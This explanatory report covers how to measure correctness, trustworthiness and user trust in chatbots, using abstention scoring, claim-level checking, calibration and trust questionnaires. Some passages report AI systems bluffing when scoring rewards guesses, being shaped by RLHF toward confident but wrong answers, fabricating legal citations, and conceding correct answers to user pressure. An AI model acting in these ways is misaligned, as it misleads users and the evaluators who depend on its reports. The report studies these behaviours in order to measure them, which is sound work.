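# Measuring correctness, trustworthiness and user trust in dialogue systems

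## What correctness, trustworthiness, trust and preference each mean

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, is a famous early example. Most of today's chatbots and voice assistants, including ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. People ask them for facts, advice, computer code and help with decisions.

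An evaluator can judge a dialogue system by checking its answers against a reference, asking users what they think of it, watching what users do with its answers, or having people vote between two answers. These methods often give different results because they measure different things. For example, users may not believe a system that is right, and a system can be popular and believed even when it is wrong.

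### Six quantities

From here on, six words have the meanings in this table.

| Quantity | Meaning | Where it belongs | What data reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether what an answer says is true, judged against evidence and not by how it reads | The system, answer by answer | Answers checked against a key or documents |
| Trustworthiness | How far the system deserves reliance, which includes being correct, admitting what it does not know and staying consistent under pressure | The system | Many tests together, some with questions it cannot answer or users who push back |
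| Perceived trustworthiness | A user's judgement of how trustworthy the system is | The user's mind | Questionnaires about its competence, honesty and so on |
| Trust | A user's willingness to depend on the system when being wrong would cost something | The user's mind | Questions about what the user would leave to it |
| Reliance | Accepting, checking or rejecting an answer | The user's behaviour | Records of what users did |
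| Preference | A choice between answers | The user's behaviour | Votes, usually between two answers shown side by side |

Correctness is a property of a single answer, while accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly. Trustworthiness is broader than accuracy. If two systems are equally accurate, but one invents an answer whenever it doesn't know and the other admits that it doesn't know, users have more reason to rely on the second.

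Whether reliance is good or bad depends on whether the answer is correct. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance, so we can learn little from a log of what users accepted until somebody has also checked the answers. Preference is behaviour too, but a person who votes for a false answer usually loses nothing.

### Where the distinctions come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) criticised earlier writers for confusing trust with its causes and results. They reduced the long lists of causes to three judgements about the other person. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. How much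 trust these judgements produce also depends on the truster, since some people trust more readily than others.

Trust itself, in their definition, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. A person takes a risk only by acting on trust, as when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee. In the model, the supervisor hands over the account only if trust exceeds the risk perceived in the situation. The result then changes the supervisor's view of the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity.

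Mayer and colleagues wanted surveys to measure the willingness, and records of actual behaviour to measure the risk-taking. They also held that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" This applies well to chatbots, since a person may sensibly trust one to tidy up an email but not to interpret a lease.

Lee and See applied these ideas to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They were concerned with people relying on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefit. Lee and See replaced the three human qualities with performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (whether its methods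 suit the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended).

Lee and See mainly argue that trust should match what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse, so raising trust is not a sensible goal in itself. When the machine's capability changes a lot, trust should change a lot with it, and it should attach to particular functions. A user who trusts a chatbot equally on spelling and on case law may have about the right amount of trust overall and still trust it too much on case law. Lee and See call the match "calibration", but in work on language models that word usually means agreement between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. The rest of this report uses only the second meaning.

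Neither account explains how a user gets from a system's real trustworthiness to a judgement of it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), tried to fill the gap with their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. Users cannot observe trustworthiness, the argument goes, so they infer it from cues, and four things have to go right:

- **Relevance.** The cue must have something to do with real trustworthiness. A human-like manner often raises trust, yet designers can give one to any system, whatever its abilities.
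- **Availability.** Users must be able to get at the cue. The quality of the training data could tell them a lot, but they may have no access to it.
- **Detection.** Users must notice it. A link that hardly stands out from the page may as well not be there.
- **Utilization.** Users must give it the right weight. Lay people seem to go more by a few experiences of their own than by the results of large-scale testing.

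A user can interpret every available cue sensibly and still misjudge the system because the cue that mattered was not available. Criticizing users for misplaced trust would not help in that case. Users also get cues from other people. A certificate or a colleague's praise conveys someone else's assessment, based on that person's or organization's standards.

The model is conceptual, and Schlicker and colleagues did not test it experimentally, but records of real conversations suggest that weak cues are common. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Among those, 31.9% of the answers referred to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The true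 gap may be smaller, since the saved conversations sometimes omitted sources that users saw on screen.

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that fluent language, human-like manners, quick and consistent replies, and convenience drive trust in chatbots more than transparency or accountability do. They draw on earlier studies and report no new measurements. Their argument implies that a developer who discloses error rates makes a system more trustworthy but may make users trust it less.

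### The same words in other hands

Readers have to check what each author means by "trust". Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) point out in *Trust Us* that the two most-cited definitions differ, with Lee and See defining trust as an attitude and Mayer and colleagues defining it as an intention. They interpret a survey item like "To what degree do you trust the AI?" as measuring perceived trustworthiness. In the table, "trust" means the intention, or willingness to depend.

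Other papers draw these distinctions differently. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a scheme of "perceived", "demonstrated" and "actual" trust, in which demonstrated trust is close to reliance and actual trust overlaps with trustworthiness. *Definition, conceptualisation and measurement of trust* (Porcheron, Lee and colleagues, 2022) typically attributes trustworthiness to the company that provides a conversational agent, whereas the table attributes it to the program. The definitions of trustworthiness covered in the review *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) range from informational fairness to transparency with human oversight.

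Treating acceptance as trust is the most troublesome habit. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, found software engineering articles that measure trust by how often programmers accept the code an assistant suggests. Programmers also accept code when they are in a hurry, and we can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether the code was good enough to accept.

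Baltes and colleagues also report a philosophical objection to describing AI in terms of trust. On many accounts, trust involves the possibility of betrayal, and a program without consciousness cannot betray anyone. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, while others have adapted theories of trust to fit machines. Evaluators don't need to settle this, because they can measure how willing people are to depend on a chatbot whether or not that willingness is called trust.

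Trustworthiness may not depend on the system alone. Schlicker and colleagues define it relative to the user's standards. A tool that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice, while an expert who does better unaided might demand 95%. They also imagine a skin cancer detector that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin, which would serve two patients unequally even if their standards were the same. The practical solution is to treat trustworthiness as a property of the system but state the task and users for which a finding holds.

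### How the quantities come apart

Suppose a user is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A chatbot replies, in one hesitant line, that the capital is Canberra, and the user dismisses the answer. The answer was correct, but the user distrusted it, which led to under-reliance.

The opposite happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, a court case that Biswas and Lin recount. Lawyers risked their professional standing by submitting judicial decisions that an AI system had made up, and a United States federal court sanctioned them.

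A user can prefer a response without trusting it or relying on it. For example, someone who asks for a running plan and is shown two might vote for the one with the neater table and the encouraging tone, then never go for a run. The vote still counts in full as a preference, even though the user did not rely on the plan.

People also rely on systems they do not much trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person. Baltes and colleagues note that many software developers doubt the accuracy of their AI assistants but use them anyway. Conversely, Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who says they trust the navigation system but stays on the usual route.

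An evaluator cannot infer one quantity from another. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who take health questions to chatbots, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on a system without affecting their trust in it. It also cautions that lowering trust to make people choose better may instead drive them to avoid a system altogether.

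Conversation logs have a similar limit. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. They classed a user as accepting an answer if the conversation moved on without a visible check or challenge. That class would include both users who checked the answer elsewhere and found it sound, and users who never considered whether it was right.

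### Preference as a training target

Preference needs particular care because developers train models on it as well as measure it. After a language model learns from text, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict which answers people will rate highly. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

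The basic procedure contains no separate test of truth. Correctness affects the outcome only as far as the people comparing answers notice it and care about it. If they tend to favour long or confident answers, the reward model can learn that preference and training can pass it on to the system. People who share the preference would then rate the system as improved, whether or not it had become more accurate.

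### Assistants A and B

One invented example illustrates all six quantities. Two dialogue systems, Assistant A and Assistant B, answer the same 200 questions. Assistant A gets 160 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. Assistant B gets 150 right and 50 wrong, and never abstains. B's answers are longer and more polished than A's.

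## Measuring whether answers are correct and uncertainty is admitted

An evaluator can measure correctness without asking people which answers they prefer. The easiest way to start is to ask the system questions that have one short answer, such as a date or a name, and check its responses against an answer key.

### Counting right, wrong and abstained

The grader sorts replies into right, wrong and abstained, and counts each group separately. These counts give four measures for Assistants A and B.

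| Measure | How to calculate it | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right ÷ all questions | 160/200 = 80% | 150/200 = 75% |
| Accuracy when answering | Right ÷ (right + wrong) | 160/180 = 89% | 150/200 = 75% |
| Guessing rate | Wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 20/40 = 50% | 50/50 = 100% |
| Net score | (Right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 140/200 = 0.70 | 100/200 = 0.50 |

The guessing rate is the number of questions a system answered wrongly, divided by the number it either answered wrongly or left unanswered. The name is slightly imprecise, since a system can also be wrong because its training data repeated a mistake. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

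A system's accuracy when answering can rise without the system learning anything. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for answers that were either correct or openly uncertain. On one question set, its accuracy when answering rose from 22.3% to 40.2% because it abstained on 55.2% of the questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong. Its overall accuracy fell slightly. Users would benefit from seeing far fewer false answers, but anyone who saw only the 40.2% might think the model knew more.

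### How much current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of scoring to 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without web search, and are told to admit ignorance rather than get an answer wrong. Another language model grades the replies. The net score runs from −100 to 100, so Assistant A's 0.70 would appear as 70. *AA-Omniscience* calls the guessing rate the "hallucination rate", and its denominator also includes partly correct answers.

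In the first results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but they guessed on 81% and 64%, respectively, of the questions they didn't answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36%, but had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by always replying "I don't know".

Models now score much higher, but they still differ widely in how much they guess. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised question set launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and has a guessing rate of roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each have a guessing rate of 4% at one setting.

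Choosing a model on the guessing rate alone would be a mistake, because a model can get a low rate by declining nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%. Fable's rate is high, but it applies only to the 21% of questions it didn't get right.

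Questions with no answer test abstention more directly. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. The best result came from gpt-5-nano, which did better than the larger gpt-5. A program that always replied "NA" would have beaten both, so a test like this needs to include some real species too.

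### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right. Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing earns 0.2 points on average. Guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the situation to an exam on which students bluff because a blank answer earns nothing. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so a test that rewards bluffing can produce models that bluff. If Assistant A had guessed on its 20 abstentions and got four right, its accuracy would have risen from 80% to 82%, but its net score would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.64.

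OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that more knowledge alone would not stop models from giving false answers, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. It adds that a model can still avoid false answers by abstaining.

The classic remedy is to penalize errors. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). In choosing L, the evaluator therefore also chooses how sure a system should be before it answers.

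| Points lost per wrong answer | Answer only if more than this sure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.10 | −1.50 |

At a penalty of three, Assistant B scores no better than a program that never answers. At nine, even Assistant A would score higher by never answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that no single penalty is right for every use, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Of the ten influential evaluations they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

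They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust. They tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four models from late 2025 or earlier. They also tried a simple safeguard, having the model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61, although its net score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Once the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty, including zero, where they changed it to pick the better of the two answers.

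The experiment also showed that the models were overconfident. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, even though the question stated the penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model that abstains sensibly when it knows the scoring might still guess in an ordinary chat, so it makes sense to test models both with and without the scoring stated.

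### Long answers, claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a single mark of right or wrong doesn't show which of them are correct. Claim-level checking marks each claim separately. FActScore, a well-known version from 2023, measures the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Marie Curie and gets this reply: "She was born in Warsaw in 1867. She was an inspiring teacher. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, and in 1911 she shared the chemistry prize with her husband." Checking this reply takes five steps.

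1. Split the text into claims that each make sense alone, with "Marie Curie" in place of "she". This reply contains six: her birthplace, her birth year, her teaching, the physics prize in 1903, the chemistry prize in 1911, and the sharing of the chemistry prize.
2. Set aside claims that nobody can check. "Inspiring" is an opinion, which leaves five.
3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim in an encyclopedia, a set of trusted documents or the web.
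4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. Here the evidence supports four. It contradicts the sharing of the 1911 prize, which Curie won alone, five years after her husband's death.
5. Combine the marks. Four supported claims out of five gives 80%, a figure known as precision.

The score depends on choices made at each step. If the checker had treated "born in Warsaw in 1867" as one claim, precision would have been three out of four, or 75%. So evaluators have to split every system's answers the same way. They also have to decide whether a claim with no evidence counts as an error, which matters a lot for obscure topics.

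A plain average gives a wrong birth year the same weight as a wrong drug dose. Artificial Analysis is stricter in one of its legal tests, giving no credit to a document that contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule suits a court filing but would be harsh for a casual summary, where most readers could tolerate one small error.

An answer can also have high precision without being useful. The reply "Marie Curie was a scientist" scores 100%, and so could an evasive answer that kept to safe generalities. Padding an answer with obvious truths can raise its precision too. Evaluators therefore need to report recall as well, which is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the reply includes. If a grader lists ten such facts, and the longer Curie reply includes four while the one-line reply includes one, their recall is 40% and 10%.

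Someone has to write that list. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians. When no list exists, evaluators can pick a number of facts that a reader would reasonably want and count supported claims up to that number. This is cheaper, but it can't tell an important fact from a trivial one. (Arena, a website known for public votes between chatbots, has a factuality ranking too.)

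### Whether a citation supports its sentence

Evaluators should score citations separately from correctness. A true sentence can cite a page that is about something else or doesn't exist, like the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. A system can also accurately report a source that is wrong.

The checker opens each source and judges whether it supports the whole sentence, part of it or none of it. Two useful figures are the share of citations that support their sentences and the share of sentences needing support that have it. Suppose an answer contains ten factual sentences that need support, four have one citation each, and three of those citations support their sentences. The system scores 75% on the first figure and 30% on the second. Reporting only the first figure would favour systems that cite rarely.

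### Calibration

Some systems give a confidence level with their answers, either as a percentage or in words. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. For N answers, it is (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)², where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

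Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a system that always said 50% would score 0.25. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator groups answers with similar confidence into bins and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers it holds.

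ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

Suppose a system answers ten questions. It assigns 90% confidence to five answers, all of which are right, and 50% to the other five, two of which are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.10. The squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.01 for each of the first five answers and 0.25 for each of the others. These add up to 1.30, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.13.

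Another system might also get seven out of ten answers right but give 70% confidence every time. Its ECE would be zero, which is perfect, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.21. Its confidence would not help users decide which answers to check. A system can therefore have a low ECE without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones, so I would not report ECE without the Brier score.

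Uncertainty expressed in words is harder to score than a numerical confidence level. Jackson and colleagues give their grader the example of a model that says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, then names two philosophers as possibilities, one of them correct. The grader must count this as not attempted. This rule keeps scoring simple, but a user might have found the hint helpful. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out how users interpret a label like "90% confident".

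### Holding a correct answer under pressure

All the tests described so far ask each question once. Real users argue, and a system that first answers correctly may change its answer when they do. Researchers have tested this since at least 2023, when *The Earth is Flat because…* (Xu, Lin and colleagues) used persuasive conversations to try to convince language models of misinformation.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a larger test by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona, published in *Scientific Reports*. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation, which produced 5,000 replies from each of seven models. People who didn't know which model had written a reply judged whether it affirmed the falsehood.

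Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed falsehoods in 0.08% of its replies, or four in total. GPT-3.5 did so in 12.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and the other four models in under 1.5%. GPT-3.5 affirmed more falsehoods over repeated attempts, rising from three of the 100 statements at the first attempt to 18 at the fiftieth. In some conversations it switched back and forth between agreeing and disagreeing. All seven models are now old, so the method is more useful than the numbers.

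The researchers also showed models their own false replies in a fresh conversation. Four of the seven models corrected every error, according to Kelley in *Study*, the university's account of the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four errors to correct.

A newer report from UNESCO and University College London found much bigger effects. Models answered 90% of neutral climate questions correctly (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). Under sustained pressure, their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and about eight in ten concessions came at the first sign of disagreement (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*).

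These results are consistent with the Arizona ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted every reply to repeated falsehoods, many of which were about things as obvious as the colour of cheese. The climate researchers started with models' correct answers and challenged them, first with plain disagreement, then with a claim of expertise, then with made-up evidence. An invented credential or study is a stronger reason to change an answer than repetition is.

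The climate report doesn't show how individual models respond to pressure. Illingworth (2026) tried to test this in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. In 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three gave in to pressure. That is too few conversations to rank the models, but the result suggests that an average over 15 models doesn't reliably show how any one model behaves.

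A false premise in a question can mislead a model, just as an argument can. Stuff (2026) published a researcher's account of asking ChatGPT about a *Good Will Hunting* scene that refers to Hitler. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described it vividly. The researcher's group then tested five models with invented film and novel scenes. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that Claude resisted the false premises best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

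An evaluator can summarize this with two rates: the share of initially right answers that turn wrong after a mistaken objection, and the share of initially wrong answers that turn right after a valid correction. Both are necessary because a system that never changed its answers would score perfectly on the first but ignore every valid correction. Repeating some questions without an objection helps show how often answers change by chance. Like pressure from users, training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate.

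### Where these measures go wrong

The second step of claim-level checking removes advice, predictions and matters of taste because checkers can't verify them. In some answers, these make up most of the text. A precision of 95% is weak evidence that an answer is correct if it covers only a tenth of what the system wrote, so evaluators should report how many claims they set aside.

Answer keys also go out of date. A system that correctly names a new minister will lose a point if the key still lists the old one. Writing a date or version number into the question helps prevent this, and Jackson and colleagues do so where it matters. However, under 2% of their original questions concerned facts first available in 2025, so their test was a weak measure of recent knowledge.

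Graders also make mistakes, and their instructions can be inconsistent. Under the AA-Omniscience grading prompt, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the key has "100 million", but "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the key has 28 million. Even a small error rate can noticeably change the results. If a grader reversed 5% of its verdicts on Assistant A's 180 answers, eight right answers would become wrong and one wrong answer would become right. Assistant A would then appear to have 27 wrong answers instead of 20, and its guessing rate would rise from 50% to 57%. People can check the grader by re-marking a random sample of its verdicts, but some answers are hard for people to judge too. In the Arizona study, Kelley notes, DeepSeek often replied with sarcasm that nobody could interpret reliably.

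The hardest problem is probably the choice of questions. AA-Omniscience began with English questions only, many from American and British sources, and used GPT-5 to write them, which might favour related models. The test also uses questions that only an expert could answer and allows no web search. Its guessing rate of 57% therefore does not show how often a chatbot with a search tool makes up an answer when it doesn't know something about train times or tax forms.

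Even a well-chosen set of questions can be too small. With 200 questions each, Assistant A's accuracy is five percentage points higher than Assistant B's, but the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the gap could easily be luck. Assistant B gives wrong answers to 25% of questions and Assistant A to 10%, a gap of 15 points with a margin of about seven. An evaluator could be fairly confident that Assistant B gives more false answers, but much less confident that Assistant A knows more.

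## Asking users how much they trust a system

To measure trust, an evaluator has to ask users about it, usually with a questionnaire. People rate several statements about a system, such as "I can trust the system", and the evaluator averages their ratings. Suppose users of Assistants A and B give ratings from 1 to 7, averaging 5.1 for A and 5.6 for B. The meaning of this half-point difference depends on what the evaluator asked, when they asked it, and which of the assistants' answers they asked about.

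### Choosing a questionnaire

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 scales for trust in technology, along with many single questions. The most widely used scale is much older than today's chatbots. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it in work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory and described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), with a journal version following in 2000. Körber's Trust in Automation scale dates from 2019.

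Two newer instruments were designed with AI in mind. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, separate a user's feelings about an agent from their judgement of its competence. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, introduce PT-LLM-8, which is specific to large language models.

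| Instrument | Items | What they cover | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 statements | Trust (seven items) and distrust (five) | Automated systems in general |
| Körber | 19 statements | Competence, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the user's general readiness to trust, and trust itself | Automated systems in general |
| Shang and colleagues | 27 pairs of opposite adjectives | Cognitive trust (18 pairs) and affective, or emotional, trust (nine) | AI agents, including conversational ones |
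| PT-LLM-8 | 8 statements | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws | The language model a person uses most |

A questionnaire's name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures. PT-LLM-8 measures perceived trustworthiness, which Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguish from willingness to rely on a system. But *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) uses an eight-item scale with nearly the same dimensions and calls the total a trust score. One item on that scale is about whether the model will keep personal data secure, which most users have no way of knowing.

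The items in the scale by Jian and colleagues measure different things. "The system is reliable" is a judgement of the system, "I can trust the system" is closer to trust, and "I am familiar with the system" is neither. McGrath and colleagues found that familiarity ratings were only weakly related to the rest of the scale.

To score this scale, the evaluator first reverses the five distrust items, so that a 2 out of 7 for "The system is deceptive" becomes a 6. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust. However, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes an earlier validation in which trust and distrust formed two separate factors, so a person could be high or low on both. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they warn that the negative wording of some items might have produced the split. Evaluators can easily report the two sets of items separately as well as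 the total.

The wording of a questionnaire can also shift ratings overall. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original scale skews ratings upwards. A mean above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that users trust a system, though comparing two systems on the same scale may still be fair.

Shang and colleagues use adjective pairs, such as "insincere" and "sincere", partly because some people tend to agree with any statement. They later dropped the insincere/sincere pair because it failed their statistical criteria. Cognitive and affective trust were strongly correlated in their data (0.78), so people who thought an agent was competent usually felt warmly towards it too. The separate emotional score could still be useful when evaluating a system that gains trust by flattering its users.

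### Reliability and validity

A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely people's answers to different items go together. If there are k items and the average correlation between pairs of items is r, the standardized version is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Yankouskaya and colleagues tested PT-LLM-8 on 752 users in the United Kingdom and reported an alpha of 0.90. Eight items with an average correlation of 0.53 would give that alpha. With the same average correlation, three items would give 0.77 and 27 items would give 0.97, so a high alpha partly reflects the questionnaire's length.

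A high alpha can also mean that a scale's items are nearly the same question. McGrath and colleagues shortened the older scale to three items on how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. The short version's alpha was 0.97, higher than the full scale's 0.95.

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what its designers intend. One way to test this is to describe two systems that differ in a known way and see whether the scores differ too. McGrath and colleagues asked people to read a short story about a virtual assistant that had helped them choose a phone plan. In one version the plan had poor reception and too little data, and in the other the customer was happy with it. Mean trust was 3.4 out of 7 for the bad assistant and 5.0 for the good one. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the assistant, although nobody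 had to use it.

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* uses a similar test with chatbots and automated vehicles, comparing a version that performs well with one that fails. Many researchers skip such validation; *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites a finding that more than half of the survey instruments in the literature came with no evidence of validity. Leschanowsky, Rech and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy, Security, and Trust Perceptions in Conversational AI*, call it an open question whether scales designed for other online settings work for conversational systems.

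Even a reliable and valid trust scale doesn't measure whether a system deserves the trust it gets. Readers of the phone plan story could tell the good assistant from the bad one because they knew what had happened. A real user often lacks that information and, according to the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, has to judge from whatever cues are visible. If those cues are misleading, the questionnaire will accurately measure misplaced trust.

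### What to ask, and when

A single question is quick, and it may be the only practical choice in a survey of thousands of people or in the middle of a conversation. But if that question is oddly worded, it can distort the whole result, and the evaluator can't calculate an alpha to check consistency. McGrath and colleagues recommend their three-item version for repeated measurements, because the full twelve-item scale interrupts people and may change how they behave. In their tests, the short version detected differences between good and bad assistants about as well as the full scale did.

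Evaluators can ask users how much they trust a system both before and after they use it and report the change, which is usually more informative than either score alone. Ratings collected beforehand mostly reflect the system's reputation and people's general attitude to technology, while later ratings also reflect what happened during use.

The evaluator must also decide whether people rate each answer or the system as a whole. PT-LLM-8 measures people's trust in their main language model, so it suits a survey of general opinion but not a comparison of two unfamiliar assistants. It may also underrepresent distrust, because people who distrust a model have probably stopped using it as their main one.

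An overall rating can also hide large differences between tasks. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Trust was highest for coding and summarizing, and among the lowest for generating citations, but students' confidence in ChatGPT's referencing was the strongest correlate of their overall trust. Frequent users also trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent users did (3.43 against 2.85 out of 5), though a one-off survey can't show whether using it increased their trust or they used it more because they already trusted it.

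Trust involves accepting a risk, but participants in most of these studies lose nothing by trusting a bad answer. Their ratings are therefore closer to opinions about a hypothetical situation, and people who say they trust a system don't always act accordingly. An evaluator can introduce a modest risk by paying a bonus for correct final decisions.

Finally, the evaluator must decide whether to tell participants if the answer was right. A large recent study found that this choice can matter more than all the others.

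### Confidence labels, sources and the truth

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studies "factuality indicators", features such as confidence labels and lists of sources that are meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. In 2025, the researchers interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they didn't agree on what "confidence" meant. Some took a confidence of 85% to mean the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during an interview. A perfectly calibrated percentage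 could therefore still mislead users.

The survey covered 1,000 adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. They rated past answers 3.39 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.14 for trustworthiness, and 81% recalled getting inaccurate information in the previous 30 days. Most said they checked answers some of the time, while only 14 said they always did and 39 said they never did. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common.

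In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. The researchers varied three things:

- **Topic.** The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug.
- **Correctness.** The answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers told people to water the plant every day, gave an acceleration of 8 instead of 2, or started the drug at 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.
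- **Indicator.** The screenshot had a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a confidence percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator. Confidence was high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

Participants rated their trust in the chatbot, learned whether its answer was correct, and then rated their trust again. They answered the question "How much would you trust the responses from this AI chatbot?" on a scale from 1 to 5.

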